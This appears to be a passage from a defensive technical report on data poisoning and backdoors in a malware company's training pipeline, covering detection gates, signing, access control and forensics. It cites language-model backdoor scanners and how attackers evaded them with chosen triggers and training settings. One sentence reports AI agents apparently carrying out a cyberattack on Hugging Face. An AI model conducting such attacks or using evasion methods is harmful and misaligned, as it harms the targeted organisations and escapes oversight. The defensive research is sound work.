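Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted a measure of backdoor resistance that did not depend on guessing the attack. They therefore built a test backdoor that is easier to learn than any an attacker would realistically use. Its trigger is a random pattern that covers 5% of the input:

*x\* = M·x + (1 − M)·P*

where *x* is the original input, *P* the pattern and *M* a mask that is 0 where the pattern goes and 1 elsewhere. A larger trigger would be easier still to learn, but an attacker who can alter that much of an input has no need to poison the training data. Patches covering 2% to 10% of an image can fool an ordinary model. Something similar holds for malware: the most heavily altered files that Dolejš and colleagues produced fooled their unpoisoned stand-in classifier in 50.8% of cases.

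To measure resistance, the defender trains a series of models on data with more and more of this poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used 27 models, with poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%. For each model, the defender measures backdoor accuracy, which is their term for the attack success rate. Plotted against the poisoning rate, backdoor accuracy stays low at first, rises steeply and then levels off. The resistance point is the rate at which the steep rise begins to slow. A simpler version takes the rate *p* at which backdoor accuracy *A* is halfway between its lowest and highest values:

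*A(p) = (A_min + A_max) / 2*

For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006%, or 3 of 50,000 images.

The same test can guide the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Developers already search for settings that give high accuracy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also searched for settings that kept backdoor accuracy low when the data contained twice as much poison as the original resistance point. They reported that this search raised resistance by a factor of three to five, although the gain on ImageNet was smaller.

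| Dataset | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Gain | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 0.035% (21 images) | 0.120% (72) | 3.4 times | 92.7%, 90.5% |
| CelebA, smiling faces | 0.031% (50 images) | 0.121% (197) | 3.9 times | 92.8%, 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.006% (3 images) | 0.032% (16) | 5.3 times | 89.3%, 86.5% |
| ImageNet, objects | 0.004% (51 images) | 0.010% (128) | 2.5 times | 57.9%, 54.6% |
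| RTE, whether one text implies another | 0.402% (10 text pairs) | 1.566% (39) | 3.9 times | 70.2%, 68.9% |

The percentages alone can be misleading. ImageNet has the lowest resistance point as a percentage of the data, but it is so much larger than CIFAR-10 that an attacker would need 17 times as many images.

More realistic backdoors needed more poison, as expected. On CIFAR-10, a strong clean-label attack had a resistance point of 0.018%, or 9 images, and a single-pixel trigger needed 0.194%, or 97 images. The new settings multiplied these figures by 3.7 and 3.0, respectively. These results support using the test backdoor as a lower limit but do not prove that no attack could need less. The method also does not cover attacks on one chosen input, which may need only one poisoned example.

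On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about ninefold reduced accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it about 100-fold reduced it by 42.4 points. Searching for resistant settings also takes time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models to find ordinary settings, 360 to find resistant ones and 27 for each of two audits. At two hours per model, the same 513 runs would take twenty of the malware company's machines a little over two days, though an audit of the existing settings would take four hours.

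The resistant settings also hurt rare classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of CIFAR-10's cat images, leaving 500, and found that these settings lowered accuracy on cats. This is probably because a model learns both backdoors and rare classes from small groups of unusual records. For the malware company, settings that make the classifier ignore fifty poisoned files may also make it ignore the first fifty files from a new malware family, so the company should check the scores of its smallest slices before adopting such settings.

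Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested their method on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share of devices that an attacker had to control from 4% to 9%. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, later studied how training settings affect backdoors in such systems. Better settings for the honest devices reduced the success rate of a strong attack called A3FL by up to 20.9 points, but also lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Lachnit and Karame also found that A3FL had appeared stronger in its original experiment partly because the honest devices' learning rate was sharply lowered just as the attack began. With a constant rate, the backdoor was much weaker after the attack ended, although the model also lost up to 9.7% of its accuracy. An attack's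 published success rate is therefore a poor guide to its success in a pipeline with different settings.

### Tolerance and detection

The resistance point measures how much poison a model tolerates before it learns a backdoor. It does not measure whether any gate would notice. Suppose the malware company plants a backdoor thirty times at each of five rates and gets these results:

| Planted records | Average attack success rate | Runs in which a gate reacted |
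|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 3 of 30 |
| 25 | 15% | 5 of 30 |
| 50 | 60% | 12 of 30 |
| 100 | 92% | 26 of 30 |
| 200 | 97% | 30 of 30 |

The company's main problem is attacks with around 50 planted records, where 18 of 30 poisoned models would reach customers with a backdoor that protects most of the attacker's files. With 10 records, the gates miss nearly every attack but the backdoor hardly works, and with 200, the backdoor works very well but the gates catch every attack. The company could make the gates more sensitive to attacks of around 50 records, or change the training settings so that a working backdoor takes 150.

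If the classifier trains on many nights of data, the company should also plant poison gradually over several nights. An attacker who sends 10 records a night for ten nights may get the same effect as one who sends 100 at once, while staying well below the level that the record filter detects.

### How much a perfect score proves

If the gates catch all of *n* planted attacks, the highest miss rate *m* consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

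*(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05*

For 30 attacks, *m* is about 10%. Gates that miss one attack in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time. If they catch 29 of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 attacks with no misses, or 600 machine-hours of training.

These figures apply only if the 30 tests are independent and alike. If the company spreads 30 attacks over six poisoning rates, it has five at each rate, and catching all five is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. If it plants the same string 30 times, it learns how reliably the gates catch that string, but little about other triggers. The company should vary the string, the programs that carry it and the random numbers used in training.

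Even a large number of tests can't show how well a check catches kinds of attack that the tests leave out. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on models that classify film reviews or hate speech. It kept the same triggers but varied how intensively the models trained on the poisoned data. Aggressive training used a learning rate five times as high and made 200 passes through the data. Conservative training used less poisoned data, went more slowly and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Each change made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger. In one case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

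The two changes defeated detectors for different reasons. Conservative training taught the model the trigger only weakly, so a detector could find the trigger in its search and still fail to flag it. Aggressive training made the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar text, which left no gradient for the search to follow. It also shifted the models' parameters away from those of the examples one detector had trained on, and that detector failed in a way related to the overfitting seen in TrojAI.

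Unlike the attacker in these experiments, an outsider who sends files to the malware company doesn't control training. But the company may change its own training settings, perhaps to raise the resistance point. If it does, it should measure the scan's detection rate again, because a weaker backdoor can be harder to find.

Planted backdoors can also help to tune a scanner. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) copies the language model to be scanned, fine-tunes ten copies on clean data and plants a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in another ten. It then chooses the scanner settings that find the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the clean copies. The defender doesn't need a separate model known to be clean. However, if the original model already has a backdoor, its "clean" copies may have it too, and the tuning could favour settings that miss it.

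On a seven-topic question dataset, one version of the scanner found at least nine of the ten backdoored models for each of four attacks. It also flagged one of ten clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 39%.

### False alarms across several gates

Each extra gate adds false alarms as well as detections. If gate *i* wrongly fails a share *fᵢ* of clean runs, and the gates fail independently, the share of clean runs that at least one gate blocks is

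*1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₖ)*

For five gates that each wrongly fail 2% of clean runs, this is

*1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%*

A nightly pipeline would wrongly block about three clean releases a month, or 35 a year. If there were one real attack a year, engineers would investigate about 35 false alarms for each attack, the same base-rate problem that affects record filters. They might well start approving blocked models without looking closely. Reducing the total to one false alarm a month would require each gate's false-alarm rate to fall to about 0.7%.

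The company can estimate these rates by replaying past nights, but it needs many of them. If a gate fails 6 of 300 clean nights, its measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Past nights may also contain poison that nobody noticed, so the company should look for a cause before it counts a failure as a false alarm.

False alarms also affect the planted-poison results. In the table of planted records, the gates reacted three times in 30 runs with only 10 planted records. Clean batches would produce about as many reactions, so this result is not evidence that the gates can detect so small an attack.

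### Choosing thresholds by cost

A stricter threshold catches more attacks and blocks more clean models, so the best choice depends on what each error costs. The expected cost per night is

*(1 − r)·f·A + r·m·B*

where *r* is the chance that tonight's batch contains an attack, *f* the false alarm rate, *m* the miss rate, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *B* the cost of a missed attack. Suppose a false alarm costs the malware company $2,000 in staff time and delayed protection, a missed attack costs $500,000, and attacks come on one night in 1,000.

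| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 35% | $195 |
| Medium | 2% | 20% | $140 |
| Strict | 5% | 10% | $150 |

The medium threshold is cheapest here by a small margin. If attacks came more often than about one night in 830, the strict threshold would be cheaper. Nobody knows the frequency of attacks that precisely, so the company should repeat the calculation with a range of values for *r* and for the miss rate. When two thresholds cost nearly the same, it can reasonably choose the one that leaves reviewers enough time to examine each alarm properly.

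False alarms also do more harm at some gates than at others. Quarantining twenty clean records barely affects the next model, so a record filter can be stricter than a gate that blocks the whole release.

### Gates that use the same signal

Suppose each of five gates catches half of all attacks. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 97%. If all five relied on the same signal, they would catch the same attacks, so together they would still catch only half. In practice, most combinations fall between these two results.

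An extra check can add little to what a filter catches. Dolejš and colleagues tested a malware filter made of three models. On the most heavily altered files, the structural model missed little of the poison, and the other two models caught only about a quarter of what it missed. Those two also probably caused most of the filter's wrong rejections of clean files.

Several gates in the nightly pipeline overlap in this way. The comparisons of the candidate with the current model and with the anchor use the same held-out files, so neither can detect a trigger that those files lack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both depend on poisoned records having unusual internal representations, so an attack that removes the difference can defeat both. A check on where records came from would be a better addition because it uses different evidence.

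The company can use the planted-poison log to decide which gates to keep. For each gate, it can compare the number of attacks that only that gate caught with the number of clean runs that only that gate blocked. A gate that regularly blocks clean models and, in 100 varied attacks, caught none that the other gates missed is a candidate for removal, unless it guards against an attack the company has not planted.

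### Attackers who know the filter

Published detection rates are often too optimistic because the attacks used in the tests were not designed to evade the filter being tested. Koh and colleagues, whose tailored attacks got past five outlier filters, warned in 2018 that testing a defence only against basic attacks might give "a false sense of security". *TraceGuard* (2026) describes the same problem for newer detectors. An attacker can also optimise against the feature that a detector measures, and several earlier attacks made poisoned and clean records look more alike inside the model without losing effectiveness.

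Many new defences have not been tested against such an attacker. *SAGE* (2026) filters training data by comparing each record with small sets of examples that someone has verified as clean or poisoned. It acknowledges that an attacker could make poison look less like the verified poison or more like the clean examples, but argues that this would be difficult because the defender chooses the examples after the attack. It leaves testing this to future work. Companies that build malware detectors have particular reason for caution, because *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) found that existing defences gave only limited protection against a poisoning attack that used valid programs resembling normal ones.

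Li and colleagues tested their scanner against an attacker who knew how it worked. The scanner ignores words that naturally suggest the target label, because "magnificent" makes any film review look positive with or without a backdoor. The attacker used such words as the trigger. The two versions of the scanner still found 8 and 10 of the 10 backdoored models when the trigger was "magnificent". Neither version found any when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", although the backdoor worked every time.

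Avoiding the scanner made this backdoor easier to notice in other ways. Other positive words, such as "excellent", activated it in a median of 42% of attempts, compared with 13% for a backdoor with an ordinary trigger. Another tool, which looks for out-of-place words in each input, also found and removed both trigger words. A gate based on different evidence can therefore be useful even if it catches few more attacks in ordinary tests.

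Adapting to a defence does not always help the attacker much. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested two defences for models that summarise text. One finds the training records with the most influence on the model and reverses their effect. The other checks whether small changes in wording alter the model's summaries unusually often. The adaptive attackers used less influential records, mixed different aims, hid the signals used for detection or spread the poison over several batches. These attacks reduced the share of normal behaviour that the first defence restored from 85.3% to between 78% and 82%, and the share of poisoned models that the second detected from 100% to between 95% and 98%. But the researchers designed both the defences and the attacks, and an attacker with more time and a reason to succeed might do better.

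The malware company can test this by giving one engineer the filters' code and thresholds, and two weeks to get a working backdoor past the gates using at most 50 records. The engineer should not see the clean held-out files, because a real attacker would not have them. The company should record the result separately from the detection rate for ordinary planted attacks, and repeat the exercise whenever it changes a filter. Two weeks is fairly short, since a real attacker can send a new batch every night and watch which releases go ahead.

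## What protects the checks and the clean dataset from tampering?

The malware company can protect the checks and the clean dataset by limiting access, signing data and models, and dividing duties among its staff. It needs all three because the checks can't be trusted unless the system that runs them is secure. Someone who can edit a threshold, a held-out label or a stored model doesn't have to evade the detector.

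Small edits can defeat the checks. If someone changes the evaluation gate's tolerance from 0.5 points to 5.0, the gate will pass a candidate nearly five points worse than the current model. Changing test labels can make a poisoned candidate look better than a clean model. In the earlier spyware example, the poisoned classifier missed 40 more of the family's test files than a clean one. If an insider relabels those 40 files as benign, which changes only 0.4% of the 10,000 test labels, the poisoned candidate scores 95% on the family and the clean current model 75%. Someone who can write to the model storage can skip both edits, wait for a clean candidate to pass every gate, and then replace its file before the release.

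### Attacks on training and build systems

Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes how X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems to test their security, used stolen credentials to replace stored models on two commercial training platforms, Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML. The SageMaker attack needed write access to the underlying file storage but only read access to SageMaker itself. The testers hid code in a model file, and when a server loaded the file, the code ran and gave them control of the server. They did not plant a backdoor in the model's behaviour, but an attacker with the same access could have substituted a model that had one.

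Hawkins recommends restricting access to the storage behind the platform, giving staff separate accounts for work on training systems, and checking the integrity of models. He also suggests looking for accounts that list the stored models, download one and upload a replacement within 24 hours.

Attackers also target build systems. In December 2024, they added a cryptocurrency miner to four releases of Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious releases were available for over 12 hours. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository that distributed them, explains the method in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The attackers first tampered with the build cache, which stores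 files for later builds to reuse. The project's own workflow then built and published the malicious versions. For a second round of releases, the attackers used an old access token that nobody had revoked.

The malware company might similarly cache the numerical features of files from earlier nights to avoid recalculating them. Someone who altered the cached features would change the training data after the arrival gate had checked the files.

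In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) provisionally traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their pipeline. If that is right, the attackers got in through a security check. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the packages, although LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes.

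The malware company's record filters and model scanners may also be third-party software. The company should run them without credentials for releasing models, and pin each tool to a specific version and hash. PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", such as refusing to install packages less than three days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, but the company would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

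Two attacks later in 2026 came closer to training data and models. In April, two versions of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, contained code that appeared to collect credentials, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). In July, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws to run code in the company's data-processing pipeline, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. OpenAI later found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The malware company faces the same risk whenever it opens a stranger's file, so its arrival gate should run isolated from the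 test set and the thresholds.

None of these accounts reports that an attacker altered training data or a trained model's parameters. In *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac describes one case of sabotage that did affect a model. Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says interns altered a checkpoint in other interns' training job. Training resumed from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model. He doesn't name the company or give a date.

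### What to sign and when to verify it

A hash reveals a changed file only if the attacker cannot also change the stored hash. A digital signature removes this weakness because an attacker who changes the file also needs the signer's private key to produce a valid signature. The signer uses this key to create a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that file.

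A model often consists of many files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that lists each file with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list. The list can cover a model's parameters, its configuration and its datasets. The malware company could use signatures throughout its nightly cycle:

| Item | Who signs it | When the pipeline verifies it |
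|---|---|---|
| A delivery of files | The source, then the arrival gate | On arrival and before the nightly freeze |
| The night's batch | The freeze job, then the filter job after it removes records | Before filtering and before training |
| Held-out files and labels | The team that maintains the test set | Before every evaluation |
| Thresholds and job definitions | The engineer who approves the change | At the start of every run |
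| The candidate model | The training platform, as soon as training ends | Before evaluation, scanning and release, and when a server loads it |
| Test and scan results | The job that produced them | Before release |

The evaluation results should include the candidate's hash. If someone replaces the model after it passes, the release job will find that the hashes differ and stop.

The signatures also create a provenance record that links each model to its batch, and each batch to its deliveries. NSA recommends signing original data at ingestion and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. When a contractor changes a label from malicious to benign, the pipeline should add a new entry with the contractor's signature and keep the old one. The company can then find every label a corrupt contractor changed, although the record won't prevent the changes.

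To stop any one person from secretly altering the data, NSA also recommends an append-only ledger, a record to which people can add entries but whose old entries they cannot change. One way to make changes visible is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

where *H* is the hash function, *eᵢ* the new entry and *hᵢ₋₁* the hash of the entry before it. Changing entry 40 changes its hash and all the later ones. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so the company should copy the latest hash every night to an account that the pipeline's administrators cannot edit.

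### Model signing and build attestations in 2026

Some model repositories already use OMS. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to Maruseac, Kaggle's software signs a model during upload and Kaggle then verifies the signature. He says training frameworks such as PyTorch might also check signatures in the future, so for now the malware company's servers would need their own check before loading a model.

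OpenSSF released version 1.1 of its signing software in October 2025, and as of July 2026, version 1.2 was due soon. The group plans to support datasets as separate signed items. The software treats a model as a collection of files, so it should need few changes to sign a dataset.

Version 2 should combine several attestations in one file. An attestation is a signed statement about an item, for example that a model achieved a certain score on a certain dataset. One proposed format puts each attestation on its own line, but Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line. If the deleted line recorded a failure, a release gate that checks only the attestations it finds would miss it. The malware company's release job should instead reject any candidate that is missing a signed pass from any required gate.

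No standard yet links all the stages from training data to a model's answers. Sharif proposes signed attestations for this purpose in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet's main standards body. Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, can record a model's origins but offer no cryptographic way to verify them.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the main framework for protecting software builds from tampering. At Build Level 2, a hosted build platform signs a record of the source code and the build process. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds, so that one build cannot alter another's cache or access the signing key.

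An attack in May 2026 showed why isolation matters. Attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and all had valid attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that they had poisoned a cache shared between workflows. When TanStack's release workflow loaded the cache, the attackers' code took the workflow's temporary signing credential from memory. The attestations correctly named the repository, workflow and build platform. The platform met only SLSA Level 2, although some reports described the packages as meeting Level 3.

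The company can apply the same requirements to training. The training job should not have access to the key that signs candidates or the credential that releases models, and it should not be able to write to a cache that other jobs trust. In the TanStack attack, the workflow's test step failed, but the malicious code had already published the packages. SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published during failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. The company could set up a similar alert for any model that is released without a matching set of passed checks.

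Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) added a Source Track, which records how each change to the source code was made and whether the required reviews took place. The malware company could use this track for its thresholds and job definitions, since it stores them as code. Tracks for the build environment and software dependencies are still in development.

SLSA also describes independent rebuilds, in which someone else builds from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. The malware company could retrain on the saved batch in a separate system and compare the two models' verdicts. The parameters would match exactly only if the company controlled all the randomness in training. A large difference could reveal a swapped model or a compromised training job, but the comparison could miss poisoned records in the batch because they would affect both models.

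### The limit of a signature

A valid signature shows only that data has not changed since someone signed it, so data poisoned before then still passes verification. Suppose a reputable source delivers fifty harmless programs that contain an attacker's byte string. The source signs the delivery, the freeze job signs the batch and the training platform signs the model. All three signatures are valid, but the model still has the backdoor.

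The same applies to the clean held-out dataset. If a contractor mislabels a spyware family before the test-set team signs the files, the signature protects the wrong labels, so the team has to audit the labels before signing. Signatures still help an investigation. If all of them are valid, the poison probably came from a source, a labeller or someone who could use a signing key.

A signature check also covers only the files it reads. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes how the security firm Eclypsium changed a model's parameters in the memory of a running machine. A check when the model loaded would have found nothing wrong. The attack requires access to certain data-centre management hardware and some security settings to be off. Nvidia, whose platform the researchers used, says strong memory protection can block it.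 Rerunning an unchanged model on an unchanged dataset, as described earlier, could reveal this tampering if the team runs the test on the live servers and the tampering alters the model's result on any of the test files.

### Who may change what

Only the arrival gate should be able to add files to the store of accepted records. Sources should send files to a separate area, and contractors should add labels as signed entries. The training job needs only read access to the night's batch.

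A separate team should hold the clean held-out dataset under its own accounts. The evaluation job should be able to read the files, but labelling contractors, the training job and developers should not. Developers should receive only limited results, because seeing repeated scores could lead them to overfit models to the test set.

A developer may propose a new threshold, but someone outside the model team should approve it. The proposal should show how the new threshold would have performed on past nights and in planted-poison tests. An approved threshold should take effect the following night, so that nobody can relax a gate to let through a candidate that has just failed.

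Releasing a failed candidate requires an override, and at least one of the people who approve it should come from outside the team that trained the model. The approval should cover a single candidate and expire before the next night's run. A log entry might look like this:

```yaml
override:
  candidate_hash: 9f2c...
  failed_gate: evaluate
  result: 0.8 points below current model
  permitted_loss: 0.5 points
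  reason: wrong labels found on 45 test files
  evidence: label-review-1182
  requested_by: model engineer
  approved_by: [security engineer, test-set owner]
  approved_at: 2026-10-06 07:40
  expires_at: 2026-10-07 00:30
```

The release job should check the approvers' signatures and the candidate's hash before it accepts the override. The entry then goes into the append-only ledger. At the false alarm rates calculated earlier, the gates would block about 35 clean releases a year. Even if the company overrode every block, a reviewer could read all the entries. The reviewer should be someone who doesn't approve overrides, and should look for patterns such as repeated exceptions for the same malware family.

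PyPI recommends human approval for each release of a software package. The nightly classifier would then need 365 approvals a year, and reviewers might soon grant them out of habit. Requiring approval only for overrides and changes to the gates would give reviewers fewer decisions and more time for each.

An administrator who can grant any permission could still bypass these rules. The company should therefore keep a copy of the logs in an account this administrator does not control, and have someone else review every permission change.

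## What should happen when a check fails?

When a check fails, the malware company should keep the current model in service, quarantine that night's batch and find the cause before repairing anything. The cause may be poisoning, data drift, wrong labels or a software fault. The company needs to know which, because it would throw away the new records its classifier most needs if it mistook drift for an attack, and would retrain on more of the attacker's data if it made the opposite mistake.

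### Finding the cause

The simplest test is to train again with the same batch, code and random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. If the second candidate passes, something probably went wrong in the first run, such as a machine reading only part of a file. If it fails in the same way, the engineer can change the seed to rule out an unlucky run, then train with tonight's code but without the newest batch. Yesterday's code produced a good model from that older data, so a failure now points to the code or settings, while a pass points to the batch.

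To separate drift from poisoning, the company can use the fixed-model test described earlier and score the current model on fresh files that its own reviewers have labelled. Drift lowers this score, but poison in tonight's batch can't affect it because the current model wasn't trained on that batch. For example, if the current model scores 97% on the old held-out files and 91% on the fresh ones, while the candidate scores 96% and 95%, malware has changed and retraining has helped. If the current model instead scores 97% and 96%, while the candidate scores 93% and 92%, training on the batch has made the model worse.

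The engineer should also compare sources. If the current model usually disagrees with 3% of incoming labels, a source that sends 156 files should produce about five disagreements. Thirty would be far too many to explain by chance. Drift tends to affect several sources at about the same time, whereas an attacker can alter only the sources they control. Clean-label poison produces no such disagreements, so the engineer should look for rare strings that many files from one source share.

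| Likely cause | Same data, code and seed | Current model on fresh trusted files | Tonight's code without the newest batch | Comparison of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning in tonight's batch | Fails again | Score holds | Passes | One or a few sources stand out |
| Data drift | Fails again | Score falls | Does poorly on fresh files | Many sources change together |
| Labelling error | Fails again | Score holds | Passes | Errors follow one labeller or antivirus engine |
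| Software fault | Passes if the fault was temporary | Score falls if the fault affects feature extraction | Fails if the fault is in the code | All sources change at once |

These are typical patterns, and two causes can occur together. The tests also cannot reveal intent. A contractor who mislabels a spyware family through ignorance does the same damage as one who does it for a bribe. In either case, the company has to correct the labels, then investigate whether the errors consistently benefit someone.

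### Can the speed of a change reveal an attack?

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners associates slow change with drift and abrupt change with attacks, because attackers often want a quick and large effect. Slow poisoning is an exception, since a steady loss of 0.3 points a night looks like drift. The guidance recommends regular retraining to correct drift, but in this case retraining would give the attacker another chance every night to poison the model.

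The rule can also fail in the other direction. The NSA's own examples of drift include a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every distance at once, and a merger that changes how employees use data.

Comparing new models with the anchor model is a better way to tell slow poisoning from drift than looking at the speed of a change. Slow poisoning makes successive models worse on the old held-out files, while the anchor still does well on them. Drift makes the anchor worse on fresh files. Before blaming an attacker for worse results on the old files, the engineer should check that the affected families still appear in the feed.

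Automatic drift detectors don't settle the question either. In *Online AutoML* (2026), Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang studied classifiers that learn continuously from the network traffic of internet-connected devices. They flipped labels or added random noise to the features at poisoning rates from 0% to 100%. EDDM, the detector that raised the most alarms, looks for errors that begin to occur closer together. The table lists some of its alarm counts for undefended classifiers.

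| Classifier | Attack | Alarms with no poison | Alarms at 40% | Alarms at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | Flipped labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging | Flipped labels | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging | Noise | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | Noise | 13 | 13 | 13 |

With Leveraging Bagging, alarms appeared only under attack, but adding noise to every record caused none. The two tree classifiers produced 13 alarms without any poison. Their accuracy of 94.2%, precision of 88.8% and F1 of 91.4% are what a classifier would get by giving every record the more common label, which suggests that they did so. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves that label in the majority, so the verdicts and alarms stay the same.

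The team also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned records. None did in the label-flipping runs, and only one of the 24 alarms in the noise run did. This comparison is hard to interpret. In the run with every training label flipped, the alarms probably came from test records, because every training record was poisoned. The poisoning rates were also very high, and the team left repeated runs to future work. Nwokoye and colleagues warn against treating a drift alarm as conclusive proof of poisoning, and their data support that warning.

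### Finding the responsible source

Suppose the tests point to tonight's batch, which comes from 64 sources of similar size. An engineer trains a model on the earlier data plus the records from 32 of the sources, then runs the gate that failed. If this model fails, the culprit is among those 32. If it passes, the culprit is among the other 32. Each round halves the number of suspects, so one culprit takes

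*log₂ 64 = 6 rounds*

or 12 hours at two hours a round. Testing every source separately would take 128 machine-hours.

With six machines, the company can finish in two hours. It numbers the sources from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary. The first run includes every source whose first digit is 1, the second run includes every source whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only runs one, three and four fail, the source causing the failures is number 101100, or 44.

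Both methods depend on reliable results. If each run gives the right answer 95% of the time, all six are right about 74% of the time. Training three models for each run and taking the majority result raises the chance that all six are right to about 96%. The company should also retrain without the identified source and confirm that the failure disappears.

Several sources acting together can defeat the search. In the planted-poison example, 50 records gave the attacker a 60% success rate, while 25 gave only 15%. If five sources each send ten poisoned records, one half of the batch might contain 20 and the other 30, and both halves could pass. The engineer can then duplicate each record in the suspect half, which may restore the attack's effect, or look for rare strings and upload times that the sources share.

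If two sources can each cause the failure alone, the first search finds one of them and the confirmation run still fails. The engineer then removes that source and searches again. If a labelling contractor caused the failure, wrong labels may appear under nearly every source, so the engineer should divide the batch by labeller instead. For slow poisoning, the engineer should combine many nights' records from each source, because one night's effect may be too small for the gate to measure.

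### Tracing a bad verdict to its training data

Sometimes a customer reports an actual malicious file that the classifier passed as benign. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from such a mistake and search for the training records that caused it. Their method works on neural networks and has four steps:

1. For each training record, calculate how the parameters of the model's last layer would change if the model "unlearned" the record and became equally unsure about every label.
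2. Divide the records into two groups with similar effects.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to unlearn one group while keeping what it learned from the rest. If the copy is at least as confident in the bad verdict as before, mark that group as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining records and repeat until no more groups can be ruled out.

The third step marks a group as innocent if

*ℓ(F(a), y) ≥ ℓ(F₋(a), y)*

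where *a* is the misclassified input, *y* the wrong answer, *F* the original model and *F₋* the copy without the group. The loss *ℓ* is low when a model gives *y* with confidence. For a simple image backdoor, the original loss averaged 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent group and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

In a test on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training records, the forensic method took 58 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. Of the records it flagged, 99.2% were poisoned (precision), and it found 98.2% of the poisoned records (recall). Spectral signatures, the record filter described earlier, had 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall in the same test. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the forensic method had at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall. The image attacks that used wrong labels poisoned 10% of the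 training data by default, much more than the malware company would expect.

Another approach, influence functions, estimates how much each training record contributed to one prediction without retraining the model. In Shan and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 backdoor, its precision and recall were below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. The team attributes the poor accuracy to the fact that many poisoned records cause the wrong prediction together, so each contributes little. *Delta-Influence* (2024) later used influence functions to identify poison for unlearning, and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends forensics to models that many devices train together.

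Shan and colleagues also tried to fool their own method, for example by adding harmless records that resembled the poison. They report that no countermeasure reduced precision or recall by as much as 4%, although in one of their published results precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. In that result, the attack worked only 21% of the time. The method can also help with diagnosis. When the team tested it on ordinary mistakes and on inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, it never identified poisoning as the cause.

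An attacker could still try to make the method blame an innocent supplier, so Shan and colleagues want reliable provenance records and a human review before anyone acts on an accusation. The method also needs a bad verdict to start from, so it cannot find a backdoor that nobody has used. If the malware company's classifier consists of decision trees, the company would need a different way to calculate each record's effect.

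### Returning to an earlier model

A company that keeps stored versions, as AWS recommends, can restore an earlier model in minutes because that model is already trained. However, the last model that passed every gate may also have the backdoor.

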